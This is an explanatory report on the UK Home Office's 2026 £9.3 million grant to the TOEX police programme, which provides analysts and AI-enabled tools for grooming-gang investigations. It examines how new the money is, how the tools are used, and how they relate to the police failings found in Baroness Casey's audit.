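# The UK Home Office's £9 million for police AI tools against grooming gangs

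## What did the Home Office announce in May 2026?

On 19 May 2026 the Home Office, the British government department responsible for policing in England and Wales, announced £9.3 million for the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme (TOEX). TOEX is a police programme that supplies analysts and software for exploitation cases, including the sexual exploitation of children by groups of offenders, or "grooming gangs". The money is for "this year", and part of it will fund AI-enabled tools for every police force in England and Wales. According to that day's Home Office news release, *Record funding to tackle grooming gangs and child sex abuse*, the tools are for searching large amounts of data, translating foreign-language text into English "in seconds", and finding links between suspects.

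Ministers emphasised equal access. Every force was to have the tools "regardless of size or local resources", so a small rural force would have the same software for exploitation cases as a large city force. The Home Office did not name the individual tools or say how it would divide the £9.3 million between software, staff and running costs. The sum is close to what TOEX was already receiving. *The Westminster lens*, Beyond the Vote's archive of parliamentary questions, includes a ministerial answer from October 2025 that put the programme's funding for that year at over £9 million.

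### The £100 million package

The TOEX money was part of a £100 million package against child sexual abuse. The Home Office gave the amounts for five parts of the package.

| Part of the package | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operation Beaconport, which reviews closed cases of group-based child sexual exploitation | £38.0 million |
| Undercover Child Abuse Online Network | £11.7 million |
| TOEX | £9.3 million |
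| National Crime Agency work on the highest-risk offenders | £8.9 million |
| National Support for Adult Survivors | £3.2 million |
| **Sum of the named parts** | **£71.1 million** |
| **Left without a published breakdown** | **about £28.9 million** |

The Home Office said only that the remaining £28.9 million, three times the TOEX allocation, would go to law enforcement and partner agencies for work on child sexual exploitation and on violence against women and girls. Many victims of such violence are adults, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the money will go to children's cases.

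Operation Beaconport receives the largest share, £38 million, which the Home Office called a tenfold increase on the £4 million the operation received at its launch in autumn 2025. An earlier government statement, *Update on Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs*, breaks the initial funding down into nearly £1 million for the National Crime Agency and £2.6 million for local forces, so "tenfold" is about right. The new money will pay for reopening old cases and for improving how forces investigate these crimes and support victims. According to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Beaconport*, TOEX helps deliver the operation, so its staff and software serve Beaconport even though the two are funded separately in the package.

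The Home Office credited the Undercover Child Abuse Online Network, which targets offenders on the internet, with 1,797 arrests and with helping to safeguard 1,748 children between April 2024 and April 2025. To illustrate the £8.9 million for high-risk offenders, the department cited the case of Jamie Beckett, who received a 23-year sentence for sexually abusing seven children. National Crime Agency investigators had built the case from digital and financial trails.

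The May release uses "this year" only for TOEX. The Home Office's *New funding to help child sexual abuse survivors in Oldham and Bradford*, released in December 2026, refers to "a record £100 million this year", which suggests that the whole package is a single year's spending. In May the department gave no totals for earlier years, so nobody can check whether the amount is a record.

### The bodies involved

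England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, each with its own chief officer and computer systems. The Home Office provides much of their funding and sets national priorities, but it does not direct investigations. The National Police Chiefs' Council brings the chiefs together and appoints a senior officer to lead on each national subject. It also leads TOEX. The National Crime Agency investigates serious and organised crime across the country and runs Operation Beaconport. Neighbouring forces pool specialist detectives and analysts in regional organised crime units, which operate at a level between the forces and the agency.

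TOEX grew out of those regional units. It was piloted in three of them in 2021/22, according to the *National Audit on Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (Casey, 2025), which the government commissioned from Baroness Casey. TOEX is separate from PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing that the government launched a month after the May announcement. PoliceAI has £75 million over three years, according to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, and it covers all types of crime.

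### Group-based exploitation and "grooming gangs"

The Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs' *Terms of reference* (2026) gives the fullest official definition of group-based child sexual exploitation and abuse. The public inquiry, which began in April 2026, defines it as involving two or more perpetrators, connected "through formal or informal associations", who take part in the sexual exploitation of children or facilitate it. A child is anyone under 18. Because the definition includes people who facilitate exploitation, a person can belong to the group without ever touching a child, by introducing a child to other men for exploitation, trafficking the child, taking payment, or letting the group use a flat.

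In the typical case Casey described, one man in the group picks out a vulnerable adolescent, often a girl in care or with a disability, and persuades her with gifts and attention that he is her boyfriend. He then passes her to other men for sex. The men use drugs and alcohol to make her compliant, and often violence to keep control. These groups tend to be loose networks of friends, relatives or workmates, and much of the difficulty for investigators is establishing who knew whom. The Home Office meant the tools for finding "relationships between suspects" to help with this.

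"Grooming gang" is the popular name for such a network, and the inquiry uses the term in that sense. Casey found that no official data set captures these gangs clearly. The nearest, a police collection called the Complex and Organised Child Abuse Dataset, covers all child sexual abuse by two or more perpetrators. It therefore includes abuse within families, in institutions and by other children, as well as by the street-level networks most people associate with the term. Casey used it to give a figure of around 700 recorded offences of group-based exploitation in 2023, but thought it highly unlikely that this reflected the true scale.

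For a long time the police did not agree on a definition either. *An inspection of the effectiveness of the police* (2023), by the official police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that forces used different definitions and struggled to separate group-based cases from other exploitation cases when inspectors asked for them. HMICFRS recommended that all forces use the definition of an "organised network" from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), an earlier national inquiry. Nearly all forces had adopted it when HMICFRS returned to the subject in 2025, though the popular term remains as loose as before.

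The term does not name a specific offence in law, so prosecutors charge individuals with particular acts. After Operation Retriever, a Derbyshire investigation that led to the conviction of 11 men in 2010, the offences ranged from rape and sexual activity with a child to false imprisonment and perverting the course of justice. A government literature review, *Characteristics of group based child sexual exploitation in the community*, notes that offences of sexual grooming and of abuse through sexual exploitation exist, but that in practice they do not fully cover this kind of offending.

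Parliament has since changed the sentencing rules. Section 83 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, requires courts to treat grooming as an aggravating factor when they sentence an adult for a listed child sex offence. An aggravating factor makes an offence more serious and can justify a longer sentence. The rule applies if the offender groomed a child, or if somebody else did and the offender knew or could reasonably be expected to have known. The second case suits gangs well. The Home Office factsheet on the Act gives the example of a man who assaults a victim groomed by another member of his gang. But the section neither defines a gang nor requires one, so the same rule covers a man who grooms and abuses a child alone. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2025) records that the MP Harriet Cross moved an amendment to add a separate provision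 on "group-based sexual grooming of a child", but the section as enacted has only the general factor.

Some academics object to the term "grooming gangs". *Failing Victims, Fuelling Hate*, an article that predates the Act, describes it as a "spurious media construct" that has been racialised from the start, and argues that no available definition separates these offenders from other groups who abuse children. The article does not dispute the crimes themselves. Its objection to the label is contested, and an official inquiry now uses the phrase in its name, but its narrower legal point still holds under the new Act because there is still no grooming-gang offence.

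Online offending by individuals is a different problem, though the two can overlap. An offender may contact a child on a public social media platform, move the conversation to an encrypted service, and obtain images without meeting the child. IICSA set out the offences that cover such conduct. Section 15 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers an adult who arranges to meet a child after grooming, and section 15A, in force since April 2017, covers sexual communication with a child. Casey put online offending at 40% of all sexual abuse crime. She also found that grooming by gangs is now as likely to start online as in person, so a single case can begin with messages from a stranger and lead to abuse by several men in a hotel room.

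### What the £9 million does not buy

Contrary to a common reading of the announcement, the £9 million does not go to police forces, and the technology it funds is mostly not for detecting abusers online.

LBC's *Police encouraged to use AI to track down grooming gangs* described the tools as "backed by £9 million" and then reported that the Home Office had "also pledged £100 million" for reviewing closed investigations and for a network to track online offenders. This wording makes the amounts sound separate, but the £9 million is part of the £100 million. LBC described the tools' functions correctly but did not name the programme, TOEX, so the £9 million sounds like a fund for new equipment.

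The Home Office gave the £9.3 million to TOEX, an existing programme whose software was already in use. Police forces get access to the tools but no purchasing budget. The TOEX Programme's announcement, *Highest Funding in UK History to Tackle Child Sexual Abuse & Exploitation*, follows the government text almost word for word, including the aim of "unifying access to proven tools". That phrase suggests wider use of existing products. Neither text mentions a system that patrols the internet.

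The tools mainly process material that police already hold. Government Technology's *Police to get new tech to tackle organised exploitation*, which reports on an earlier expansion of the programme in 2025, describes two of them. The Data Analysis and Review Tool searches large amounts of digital data for patterns of communication and for relationships between suspects. TOEX Translate translates foreign-language text in bulk from seized mobile devices. Either could reveal an unknown suspect, for instance a man whose number keeps recurring in the messages on someone else's phone, so the word "detection" is defensible, although officers must have the phone first. Within the £100 million, the undercover network, which receives £11.7 million, is chiefly responsible for finding offenders online.

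### First reactions

The earliest responses were favourable. The most prominent came in the government's own release, which was unlikely to include criticism. Chief Constable Becky Riggs, who leads on child protection for the National Police Chiefs' Council, called the investment "a significant step forward". Of the outside figures the Home Office quoted, only she discussed the technology, predicting that it would "transform the pace at which we can identify and disrupt offenders". She gave no measurements to support the prediction.

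Jav Oomer, the National Crime Agency's director of investigations into child sexual abuse, welcomed what he called the "continued" funding of the agency's work. He warned that offenders were becoming more skilled with technology and producing more sadistic material. He said the work the agency coordinates across British policing leads to almost 1,000 arrests a month and safeguards about 1,200 children.

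In the release, Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of the National Association for People Abused in Childhood, called the funding "a positive and necessary step" and said there was "still a long way to go". She spoke about prevention and support for survivors and did not mention AI. Her association helps to lead the work on victim engagement in the national police taskforce on child sexual exploitation, so she knows the programme well but also has a part in it. Outside the release, the Labour MP Jess Asato, who had worked for a national children's charity, welcomed the package that week in *Record £100 million to fight child sex offences and protect victims*. She listed the TOEX money as part of the package and repeated the government's account of what the tools do.

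Jess Phillips made her remarks on the tools during the 2025 expansion, which opened the software to all police forces, when she was minister for safeguarding and violence against women and girls. Government Technology reported that she called the exploitation of children by grooming gangs "one of the most horrific crimes" and presented the wider access as part of the response to Casey's audit, along with the national inquiry and the new police operation. Satvir Kaur held the post by December 2026.

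## Is the £9 million new money, and what does it pay for?

Very little of the £9.3 million for 2026-27 is new. The best evidence is a written parliamentary answer of 11 September 2025 by Sarah Jones, the policing minister (*Exploitation*, 2025, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament). She put TOEX's grant for 2025-26 at £8.8 million. To this she added £426,000, which a fellow minister had announced that August, for extending the tools to every force in England and Wales. The £9.3 million is £74,000, or 0.8%, more than the 2025-26 total of £9.226 million.

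The Home Office rounded both of the larger figures to the nearest £100,000, so the true change could be anything from a very slight fall to a rise of nearly 2%. Inflation probably cancels out any rise. The government's *Financial resilience framework* puts the growth in total police force funding for 2026-27 at up to 4.7% in cash and 2.7% in real terms, which implies inflation of about 1.9%. At that rate, TOEX needed about £9.4 million to keep its purchasing power.

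The figures for the two years seem to cover the same things. Jones said the £8.8 million was for intelligence, analytical and technical expertise, and in the May 2026 release, the £9.3 million is the grant for the whole programme, including the tools. But if officials regarded the £426,000 as a one-off cost of the rollout, the underlying grant rose from £8.8 million to £9.3 million, so the new money would still be about £500,000, a 5.7% increase.

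In the Home Office release, Chief Constable Becky Riggs called the funding "additional investment in advanced technology". That description fits at most the half million. The release itself never says that the £9.3 million is new, although the headline "Record funding" could easily lead a reader to think so.

### From three regions to 43 forces

TOEX began as a pilot in 2021 and counts its impact from 1 October that year, because the pilot needed some months to get going. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *The TOEX Programme*, a case study on a national police website, the Home Office provided an additional £6.5 million a year for three years from April 2022, and TOEX expanded from its pilot to teams across the country.

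The real increase came in 2025, when the grant rose to £8.8 million, about 35% more than £6.5 million. However, the word "additional" leaves open whether TOEX had other Home Office money in the earlier years. *Funding Streams*, a page on the TOEX Programme's website, attributes the increase to the programme's operational record and the expected savings from its software.

TOEX introduced the software after the analysts. It launched the Capabilities Environment, the secure cloud platform officers use to access the tools, in late 2023, according to the TOEX Programme's *Evaluation Pack* (2024). By August 2025, all nine regional organised crime units and 13 of the 43 forces had access. On 6 August, the Home Office announced the £426,000 in *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs* and promised access for "every police force in England and Wales". Officers could use the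 tools in any criminal investigation, not only those concerning exploitation.

The money came to about £14,000 for each of the 30 forces still without access. The amount could be this small because a force has almost nothing to install. The TOEX Programme's *Home Office Backs National Rollout of Groundbreaking TOEX Tools* describes a UK-hosted platform that forces can use free of charge, without extra software or changes to their own systems.

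Forces joined quickly. The TOEX Programme's *Evaluation Pack* (2025) records that TOEX had accepted 26 forces for onboarding by 26 August. Two weeks later, Jones counted 15 forces using the tools and ten more joining. By April 2026, all 43 forces had access, as did the British Transport Police and the National Crime Agency, according to the TOEX Programme's *Evaluation Pack* (2026). When the Home Office announced in May that all forces would be able to use the technology, they had already had access for at least a month.

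It is harder to tell how much each force uses the platform. The TOEX Programme's *Q4 2025-26 Evaluation*, a two-page summary from the same month, goes further than the full report and describes all 43 forces as "using" it. Neither document breaks the users down by force, so a few large forces could account for most of the 5,780 registered on 20 April. The TOEX Programme's *Q1 2026-27 Evaluation*, from July, gives 5,760 registrations, the same number as the summary three months earlier. TOEX probably carried the old figure over, in which case nobody outside the programme knows whether take-up grew after the May announcement.

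### Plans for 2026-27

The grant does pay for another round of development this year. TOEX aims to develop six applications a year, and its technical lead, Pat Thompson, reported in April that it had done so on time and on budget for the two years the platform had been running. The count is a little generous because it includes the App Directory, the page where users open the other tools and find training material.

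Thompson's plan for 2026-27 was still unfinished in April. It kept the six-application structure and had three parts:

- additional modules for Operation Beaconport, covering file transfer and national analytics
- up to four new applications for investigators, which TOEX would choose once it knew how much work Beaconport needed
- improvements to existing applications

Beaconport had already given the platform a new role, collecting data on group-based cases from every force. The operation needed this data after Casey's audit, and TOEX built a collection system on the Capabilities Environment within three months. The new modules would extend that work. The Home Office has not said whether the £9 million or Beaconport's own £38 million will pay for them, which may make the two budgets hard to separate.

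### Staff and software

TOEX consists mainly of staff. In April 2026 it had 152 posts, of which 130 were filled, 15 were vacant, and the rest were on hold or belonged to staff on secondment or maternity leave. The posts include researchers, intelligence officers, analysts and managers. Most are in regional teams, which a national team coordinates. Nineteen people joined during 2025-26 and 22 left.

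The workforce has hardly grown. TOEX had filled 123 posts in January 2024 and 130 in the summer of 2025, out of about the same total. Over the following months, the number of forces with access to the software more than tripled with no growth in staff, so small forces are getting the tools without an analyst to go with them.

An investigation in Sussex shows what the analysts do. The force suspected a man of running a brothel and asked TOEX to look into his role and his wider network. TOEX staff put his payments to adult-services websites, his travel abroad and police visits to the address on a single timeline. An analyst then set out several possible explanations and tested each against the evidence, and colleagues reviewed the result. The team submitted 49 intelligence reports and recommended ten people for safeguarding. A Sussex detective inspector said the analysis helped justify closing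 the investigation. The work didn't depend on AI and took skilled staff a lot of time.

TOEX has not published how it divides its budget between people and software. Its evaluations are meant to answer five questions, including one about "costs incurred and savings made", but the public editions don't answer that one. In January 2024 TOEX removed the sections on costs and on the technical platform before publication, "for operational security reasons". The 2025 and 2026 editions list the question about costs but end before reaching it.

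Salaries, pensions and other employment costs could take up most of the grant, since £9.3 million divided by 152 posts is about £61,000 a post. Running the software can be much cheaper. Science & Technology in Policing reported that an early version of the translation tool had processed 211 million characters for £1,700. At that price, the 2.56 billion characters that TOEX translated in 2025-26 would have cost a little over £20,000. The price may have changed since, and this estimate leaves out developers, hosting, security testing and support, which must cost far more than the translation itself.

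TOEX has other income besides the Home Office grant. The Police Uplift Programme, the government's drive to recruit more police officers, allocated some of TOEX's officer posts to the regions in 2022, and regional units and local forces continue to support them. The regional units get about 30% of their funding from the Home Office and about 70% from police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who set local police budgets, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Slavery*. Local taxpayers therefore probably pay part of the cost of TOEX, which makes the programme somewhat more expensive than £9.3 million.

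The Home Office counts all of the grant towards its £100 million for tackling child sexual abuse, but most of TOEX's cases concern something else. By April 2026, 22% of the cases it had supported (252) involved child sexual abuse or exploitation, and about a third involved crimes of any kind against children. Much of the rest was organised immigration crime, or modern slavery and human trafficking, including the sexual exploitation of adults. If spending were proportional to the number of cases, about £2 million of the £9.3 million would go on child sexual abuse. The true share could be well above or below that, because one complex grooming case can occupy a team for much longer than a routine request. TOEX took on 74 child sexual abuse cases in 2025-26, up from 63 the year before.

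### The tools

The table lists the platform's nine main tools, with descriptions condensed from the TOEX Programme's *TOEX Tools* and its evaluations. The third column shows which ones TOEX says contain machine learning, meaning software that has learned its task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules.

| Tool | What it does | Machine learning | Use in 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
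| Translate | Translates foreign-language text from seized phones in bulk | Yes | 2.56 billion characters |
| Transcribe | Turns speech in audio and video, including police interviews, into text | Yes | 396,643 minutes |
| DART (Data Analyser and Review Tool) | Searches data from phones and other devices for patterns and relationships | No | 1,440 uses |
| ICE (Intelligence Classification Engine) | Flags text that may concern child sexual exploitation | Yes | 147 uses |
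| Scan Assist | Picks names, places, vehicles and identifiers out of free text so that analysts can map links | Yes | No annual figure; launched in early 2026 |
| Companies House | Shows links between companies and people | No | 7,852 uses |
| Wing-It | Searches the past 12 months of flight data for UK airports | No | 6,316 uses |
| Map Scraper | Finds all businesses of a chosen type in a chosen area on Microsoft's Azure maps | No | 784 uses |
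| Client Eye | Portal for national police work on adult sex work, launched in August 2025 | No | 6,988 uses |

Ministers have called the suite "AI-enabled", but TOEX says only four of the tools, fewer than half, use AI. Two of them, Translate and Transcribe, run on Microsoft's commercial models, and TOEX developed models specifically for the other two, ICE and Scan Assist. The four do not include DART, the tool that comes closest to the promise of finding "relationships between suspects".

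Officers used the company search tool more than 50 times as often as ICE, the only tool on the list built specifically to spot child sexual exploitation. They used ICE 147 times across 43 forces, which is very few even though a single use may cover many documents. Forces also had ICE for less than a full year, as it was not on the list TOEX published in August 2025.

The money also supports some technology outside this list. Since May 2021 TOEX has run a data platform that combines crime, intelligence and custody records from nine forces, most of them in the east of England. Its dashboards cover missing people, violence against women and girls, and child sexual exploitation. Thompson called it "an underutilised resource". Its future is uncertain because it depends on a records system that seven of the nine forces are considering leaving. TOEX staff also have specialist products that many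 forces lack. A Derbyshire detective sergeant said that one investigation "would not have gained any traction" without Traffic Jam, a program that the regional team had but the force did not.

### PoliceAI and the National Police Service

PoliceAI has a separate and much larger budget than TOEX. Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) announced it on 27 January, with £115 million from the Home Office and a start planned for April. The centre opened on 10 June with £75 million, which the Home Office presented as part of a three-year, £140 million programme that also pays for 40 more live facial recognition units. The department did not explain how the £115 million relates to either figure, so the difference may reflect a new way of dividing the money rather than a cut. In 2026-27 PoliceAI is to trial software in up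 to ten forces. The software sorts and summarises digital evidence, which is close to what DART does.

Neither announcement mentions TOEX, and the Home Office has not said that the programme will join PoliceAI. TOEX is more likely to become part of the planned National Police Service, a new national force. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, reported in *Police.AI* that the service would merge the National Crime Agency, counter-terrorism policing and the regional organised crime units, where TOEX's teams work. The Police Digital Service, which has been helping TOEX fit its software into national plans, will also join, according to the trade publication Computer Weekly. PoliceAI is due to join too. If all this happens, TOEX's hosts, technical partner and nearest rival will be in one organisation, and somebody will have to decide whether TOEX needs to remain a separate programme. That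 decision looks some way off. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* still described PoliceAI as part of the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, and the government had yet to introduce its Police Reform Bill.

### After the change of government

Two months after the funding announcement, on 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and dismissed several of Starmer's allies, as the Khaleej Times' *New UK PM Burnham reshapes cabinet with key appointments* (2026) reported. But Labour stayed in power, and the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) confirmed that Shabana Mahmood, who had announced the £100 million, would remain Home Secretary.

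The package appears to still be in place. In December the Home Office said it was "already providing" the £100 million and listed "enhancing the police response" among the purposes, but it did not mention TOEX by name. TOEX's July evaluation shows the programme operating as usual, but its figures stop two weeks before Burnham took office. TOEX is probably receiving its £9.3 million as planned, since a department seldom withdraws a grant partway through the year while still advertising the total.

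Funding for the next financial year is less certain, because the May announcement covered only "this year". TOEX had earlier submitted a business case to the Home Office for the next funding cycle, asking for further gradual expansion. In the longer term, it wants the National Police Chiefs' Council to take over funding its technical work, so that the tools no longer depend on government spending reviews.

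## Which police failings were the tools meant to repair?

Ministers presented the 2025 rollout of the TOEX tools as part of their response to Baroness Casey's audit. Casey found police records scattered across systems that officers could not search together, and software can help with that. She also found police and prosecutors who disbelieved children, dropped cases or avoided awkward subjects. Software would help much less with those failings, because officers sometimes had the information and did not act on it.

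### The audit and its recommendations

In January 2025 opposition parties and campaigners demanded a national statutory inquiry into grooming gangs, which would have legal powers to compel witnesses and obtain documents. The Labour government refused, offered support for local inquiries instead, and asked Casey for a quick national audit. In *Another Question Starmer Dare Not Not Answer*, the Substack writer rajamiah, a fierce critic of the government, recounts that Labour MPs voted down a national inquiry that month and that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, changed his position on 14 June after reading the audit. The Victims' Commissioner's *Statement on Baroness Casey’s audit of group-based child sexual exploitation and abuse* records that the government accepted all 12 of the audit's recommendations.

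Casey's team did its fieldwork between March and May 2025. They visited police forces and councils, met survivors, and read research, crime statistics and forces' own assessments of exploitation in their areas. They also examined 50 reviews that local child protection bodies had written after serious cases, 31 of them about group-based abuse. This approach was better for finding recurring faults, which appeared in review after review, than for measuring how common each fault is. Many of the most striking details come from officers and forces the audit does not name. Casey also wrote that she could not verify everything survivors had told her, though she believed them.

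She could not establish the scale of the problem. Around 500,000 children a year are likely to experience sexual abuse of some kind, but the police recorded just over 100,000 offences in 2024. About 60% of these involved physical contact, and forces had flagged an estimated 17,100 of the contact offences as child sexual exploitation. A flag is a label that lets analysts find and count cases. The Crown Prosecution Service, which decides whether to charge suspects in serious cases, had a flag for child sexual abuse but none for exploitation. When the audit team asked the courts service for cases of group-based exploitation, its managers asked court staff to list them from memory, which produced nothing usable.

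Six of the recommendations bear on how the police gather and use information.

| No. | Wording | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "A national police operation and national inquiry" into child sexual exploitation | Forces review ten years of cases that ended without prosecution, and search police and council records for children at risk |
| 4 | "make mandatory the collection of ethnicity and nationality data for all suspects" | Applies to child sexual abuse and criminal exploitation cases |
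| 5 | "Mandatory sharing of information should be enforced between all statutory safeguarding partners" | Covers the police, councils and health services, with inspectorates checking compliance |
| 6 | "The Department for Education should move swiftly to introduce unique reference numbers for children" | Lets agencies match their records on the same child |
| 7 | "Police information systems should be upgraded." | Forces can search their own records, link intelligence and use the children's reference numbers |
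| 8 | Investigations "should be approached like Serious and Organised Crime" | Detectives use the methods of major investigations |

Only the seventh recommendation mentions TOEX. In the explanation below it, Casey noted that some areas already used AI to search across several systems, and that "capabilities like TOEX can help areas in this respect". She thought the police could make such improvements "quickly and incrementally", without an entirely new computer system. This supports spending on search tools, but it is a brief endorsement in a long document. None of the 12 recommendations mentions translation.

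### Failures of information

Some forces reportedly had around 100 separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. An officer looking for everything the force knew about a child had to search them one at a time. Because rules barred entering the same information twice, a report that a girl had gone missing might be in only one system. About seven in ten sexually exploited children have also been reported missing, so an officer who overlooks those reports misses one of the best warning signs.

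Searching across force boundaries was harder still. The Police National Database was set up in 2011 so that forces could share intelligence, but only officers with a licence can use it, and Casey heard of waiting lists of up to 18 months. One force had uploaded nothing for more than a year. Officers from regional organised crime units described travelling long distances to read information on a colleague's screen. Gangs often move children between towns, and each force boundary they cross makes it less likely that one officer will see the whole pattern.

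Council and police records also differed on the risks to the same children. In 2023/24 children's services in England identified concerns about sexual exploitation in 13,860 assessments, over 30% fewer than six years earlier, while the police were recording more child sexual abuse. The audit team learned of a 13-year-old girl who was on a child protection plan for neglect, although three men had raped her. One force compared its list of vulnerable children with the council's and found that children's services had not recorded many of them as at risk.

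Faster search could have changed the outcome in cases like these, and West Yorkshire provides the best evidence. In 2016, after the scale of abuse in neighbouring Rotherham had become known, a police analyst named Paul Smith devised a way of finding victims whom the force had missed. He searched for anyone who had been under 18 between 2007 and 2014 and who met at least one of three conditions:

- they had regularly gone missing
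- they had been the victim of a sexual crime
- the police or a partner agency held intelligence about them relating to sexual activity

The search produced hundreds of names, which the force scored and ranked by vulnerability. With the help of this method, West Yorkshire Police have secured 210 convictions in 24 operations, with sentences totalling more than 2,331 years. Casey recommended the method as a national model. The audit does not estimate how many of those convictions the force would have obtained without it, and detectives still had to find the people on the list and win their trust. But the force already held much of the information, which became useful once it was searched properly.

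TOEX's current tools only partly meet this need. Translate, Transcribe and DART, the program that searches phone data, mainly work on material from a particular investigation. They do not connect a force's 100 systems or provide more licences for the national database. A force can get a wider search by asking for a TOEX analyst, since the programme's staff can access all UK law enforcement databases. TOEX's older data platform is probably the technology closest to what the audit called for, but it covers only nine forces.

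Translation could matter a great deal in a few cases. In 2024 a court jailed four members of a Newcastle gang, three from Syria and one from Kuwait, for raping a 13-year-old girl. Detectives in such a case may well have Arabic messages to read. But in many of the best-known cases, the victims and the professionals trying to help them were reporting the abuse in English.

Searching police files cannot recover information that officers never recorded, and the police data on group-based abuse gave no ethnicity for about two-thirds of perpetrators. The 2023 figures showed that at least 28% of perpetrators were white. Among those whose ethnicity was recorded, the proportion was 88%, and Casey criticised officials for publishing that figure as though it described all offenders. She found better records in three police areas, where men from Asian ethnic backgrounds were over-represented among suspects,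 but she would not draw a national conclusion from them.

### Failures of judgement

A search tool may achieve little when the police already have the warning, as they did in Rochdale. In the early 2000s Sara Rowbotham and her colleagues at the Crisis Intervention Team, an NHS sexual health service, repeatedly told the police and children's social care that groups were sexually exploiting children in the town. They made over 100 referrals of children to the police. An independent review in 2024, which Casey summarises, found widespread exploitation in Rochdale from 2004 to 2013 and significant failings in the official response. Agencies had not addressed the threat when it emerged between 2004 and 2007. The authorities openly criticised Rowbotham and Maggie Oliver, a Greater Manchester detective who also raised concerns.

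Software might have helped a little. If several referrals named the same man or address, a program could have linked them within minutes and given a detective a lead. But the health workers had already done the hardest part, recognising the pattern and reporting it. Translation would not have helped with their referrals. The children mainly needed somebody senior to decide that the reports deserved a proper investigation.

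Automatic warnings leave a record that supervisors and inspectors can check, which could make them harder to ignore in a well-run force. The Rochdale referrals also left a record, but it did not protect the children at the time.

Officials often saw exploited children as offenders or as willing participants. Between 1989 and 1995 the police issued almost 4,000 cautions to children aged 10 to 18 for offences relating to prostitution, and Parliament removed the term "child prostitution" from the law only in 2015. In Rotherham, the authorities treated children who went missing from care with less urgency because "they always came back". A program that counted those absences would have shown them becoming more frequent, but officials could still have misread the figures as proof of bad behaviour.

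Prosecutors made similar mistakes. They dropped some early cases because their guidelines stressed how reliable and consistent a witness was, and many of the children had gaps in their memories from the drugs and alcohol the gangs had given them. The guidelines changed in 2013, but Casey still found that convictions for rape of a child under 16 amounted to 35% of prosecutions in 2024, compared with 67% for rape of a child under 13. This gap fits what practitioners told her about juries and lawyers seeing teenagers as adults who can consent, though the percentages are not true conviction rates, since a prosecution and its verdict may fall in different years.

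Digital evidence could help here, because messages, photographs and location data can support an account that has gaps, though they can also damage it. Casey describes a recent case in which two men faced several rape charges after one of them groomed a girl online. The defence showed that one of the children had exchanged sexual messages with a defendant before they met, which she had been too ashamed to mention. That was one of several reasons the rape case failed, and the men were each sentenced to less than five years for lesser offences. A faster search of the phones might have warned prosecutors about the messages and given them time to explain the grooming to the jury, but it would not have changed how the court regarded a teenage girl who had sent them.

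Software is even less able to repair the fear of discussing ethnicity, because staff who were reluctant to discuss the facts generally knew them already. The audit found that many organisations avoided the subject for fear of appearing racist or raising tensions. Police forces reported that councils had discouraged them from publicising convictions, even though publicity often encourages other victims to come forward. After a series of convictions, one council promised training materials for its local Pakistani community, repeated the promise in later plans, and replaced it 18 months later with a vaguer commitment.

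Some decisions to close a case are hard to classify. An overworked detective may abandon a line of enquiry that a colleague with more time would follow, and the file will look the same as one closed because the detective did not believe the victim. Faster tools could prevent some closures where overwork was the cause, but the audit gives no figure for how many there were.

### The earlier inspection

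Police data was known to be weak before 2025. In December 2023, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reported on group-based exploitation after inspecting six forces, two regional organised crime units and the National Crime Agency. It looked for "problem profiles", the documents in which a force's analysts set out what they know about a type of crime in their area. Only two of the six forces had completed one on child sexual exploitation in the previous year, and only one of those covered group-based offending. HMICFRS also asked all 43 forces and found that only 24 had a profile, and only half of those updated it annually.

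Police Professional's *Police not doing enough to tackle group-based child sexual exploitation, report finds* lists unreliable data collection and a failure to prioritise intelligence among the problems. The failure to prioritise intelligence makes a purely technical explanation less convincing. Old computer systems make a profile slower to write, but 24 forces still produced one, and the others had presumably assigned their analysts to other work.

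HMICFRS and Casey agreed that the data on ethnicity was poor, but interpreted the available evidence differently. HMICFRS examined 27 investigations and found that they did not support the public perception that most offenders are of Pakistani or South Asian origin, a perception it thought media coverage might have influenced. Casey put more weight on local data from three forces and on the many convictions of Asian men. Both can be right, since a group can be over-represented among offenders without being the majority. Neither the 27 investigations nor the data from three police areas can establish the national pattern.

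In October 2025, HMICFRS found that practice had improved but that four of its 2023 recommendations were still outstanding. It made six more, including one for a national data collection system. Some officers and analysts did not understand the new common definition well enough to apply it consistently, according to Police Professional's *Police response to group-based CSE has improved*. TOEX's collection system for Operation Beaconport may help with the national count, but the results will depend on how officers in each force classify their cases.

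### The workload argument

The practical case for the tools is that one investigation can now produce more digital evidence than a team can read. In November 2026, Hampshire Police announced at least 33 arrests in an investigation into men suspected of sexually exploiting teenage girls in Southampton. LBC's *Police make 33 arrests in investigation into suspected child sexual exploitation* reported that officers had seized more than 80 mobile phones and were still reviewing them. One man had pleaded guilty to sexually assaulting a 17-year-old. Another was due to stand trial in December, charged with offences against a 15-year-old, including rape. Neither the LBC article nor IBTimes UK's *Southampton Grooming Gang Probe Leads to 33 Arrests* mentions TOEX or identifies the officers' software.

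If each of 80 phones held 20,000 messages (an assumption, not a figure from the investigation), one officer reading ten a minute would need almost 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, to read all 1.6 million. That leaves out photographs, voice notes and anything in a foreign language. Officers looking for shared contacts by comparing the phones two at a time would have 3,160 pairs to check, a kind of comparison that computers do very well.

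The wait affects safety as well as costs. Hampshire Police said suspects were on strict bail conditions while officers reviewed the phones. Casey heard from victims elsewhere who had lived near defendants on bail. Some reported threats from defendants or their families before trial, and some withdrew. If software finds the important messages in the first week, detectives can identify other children at risk much sooner.

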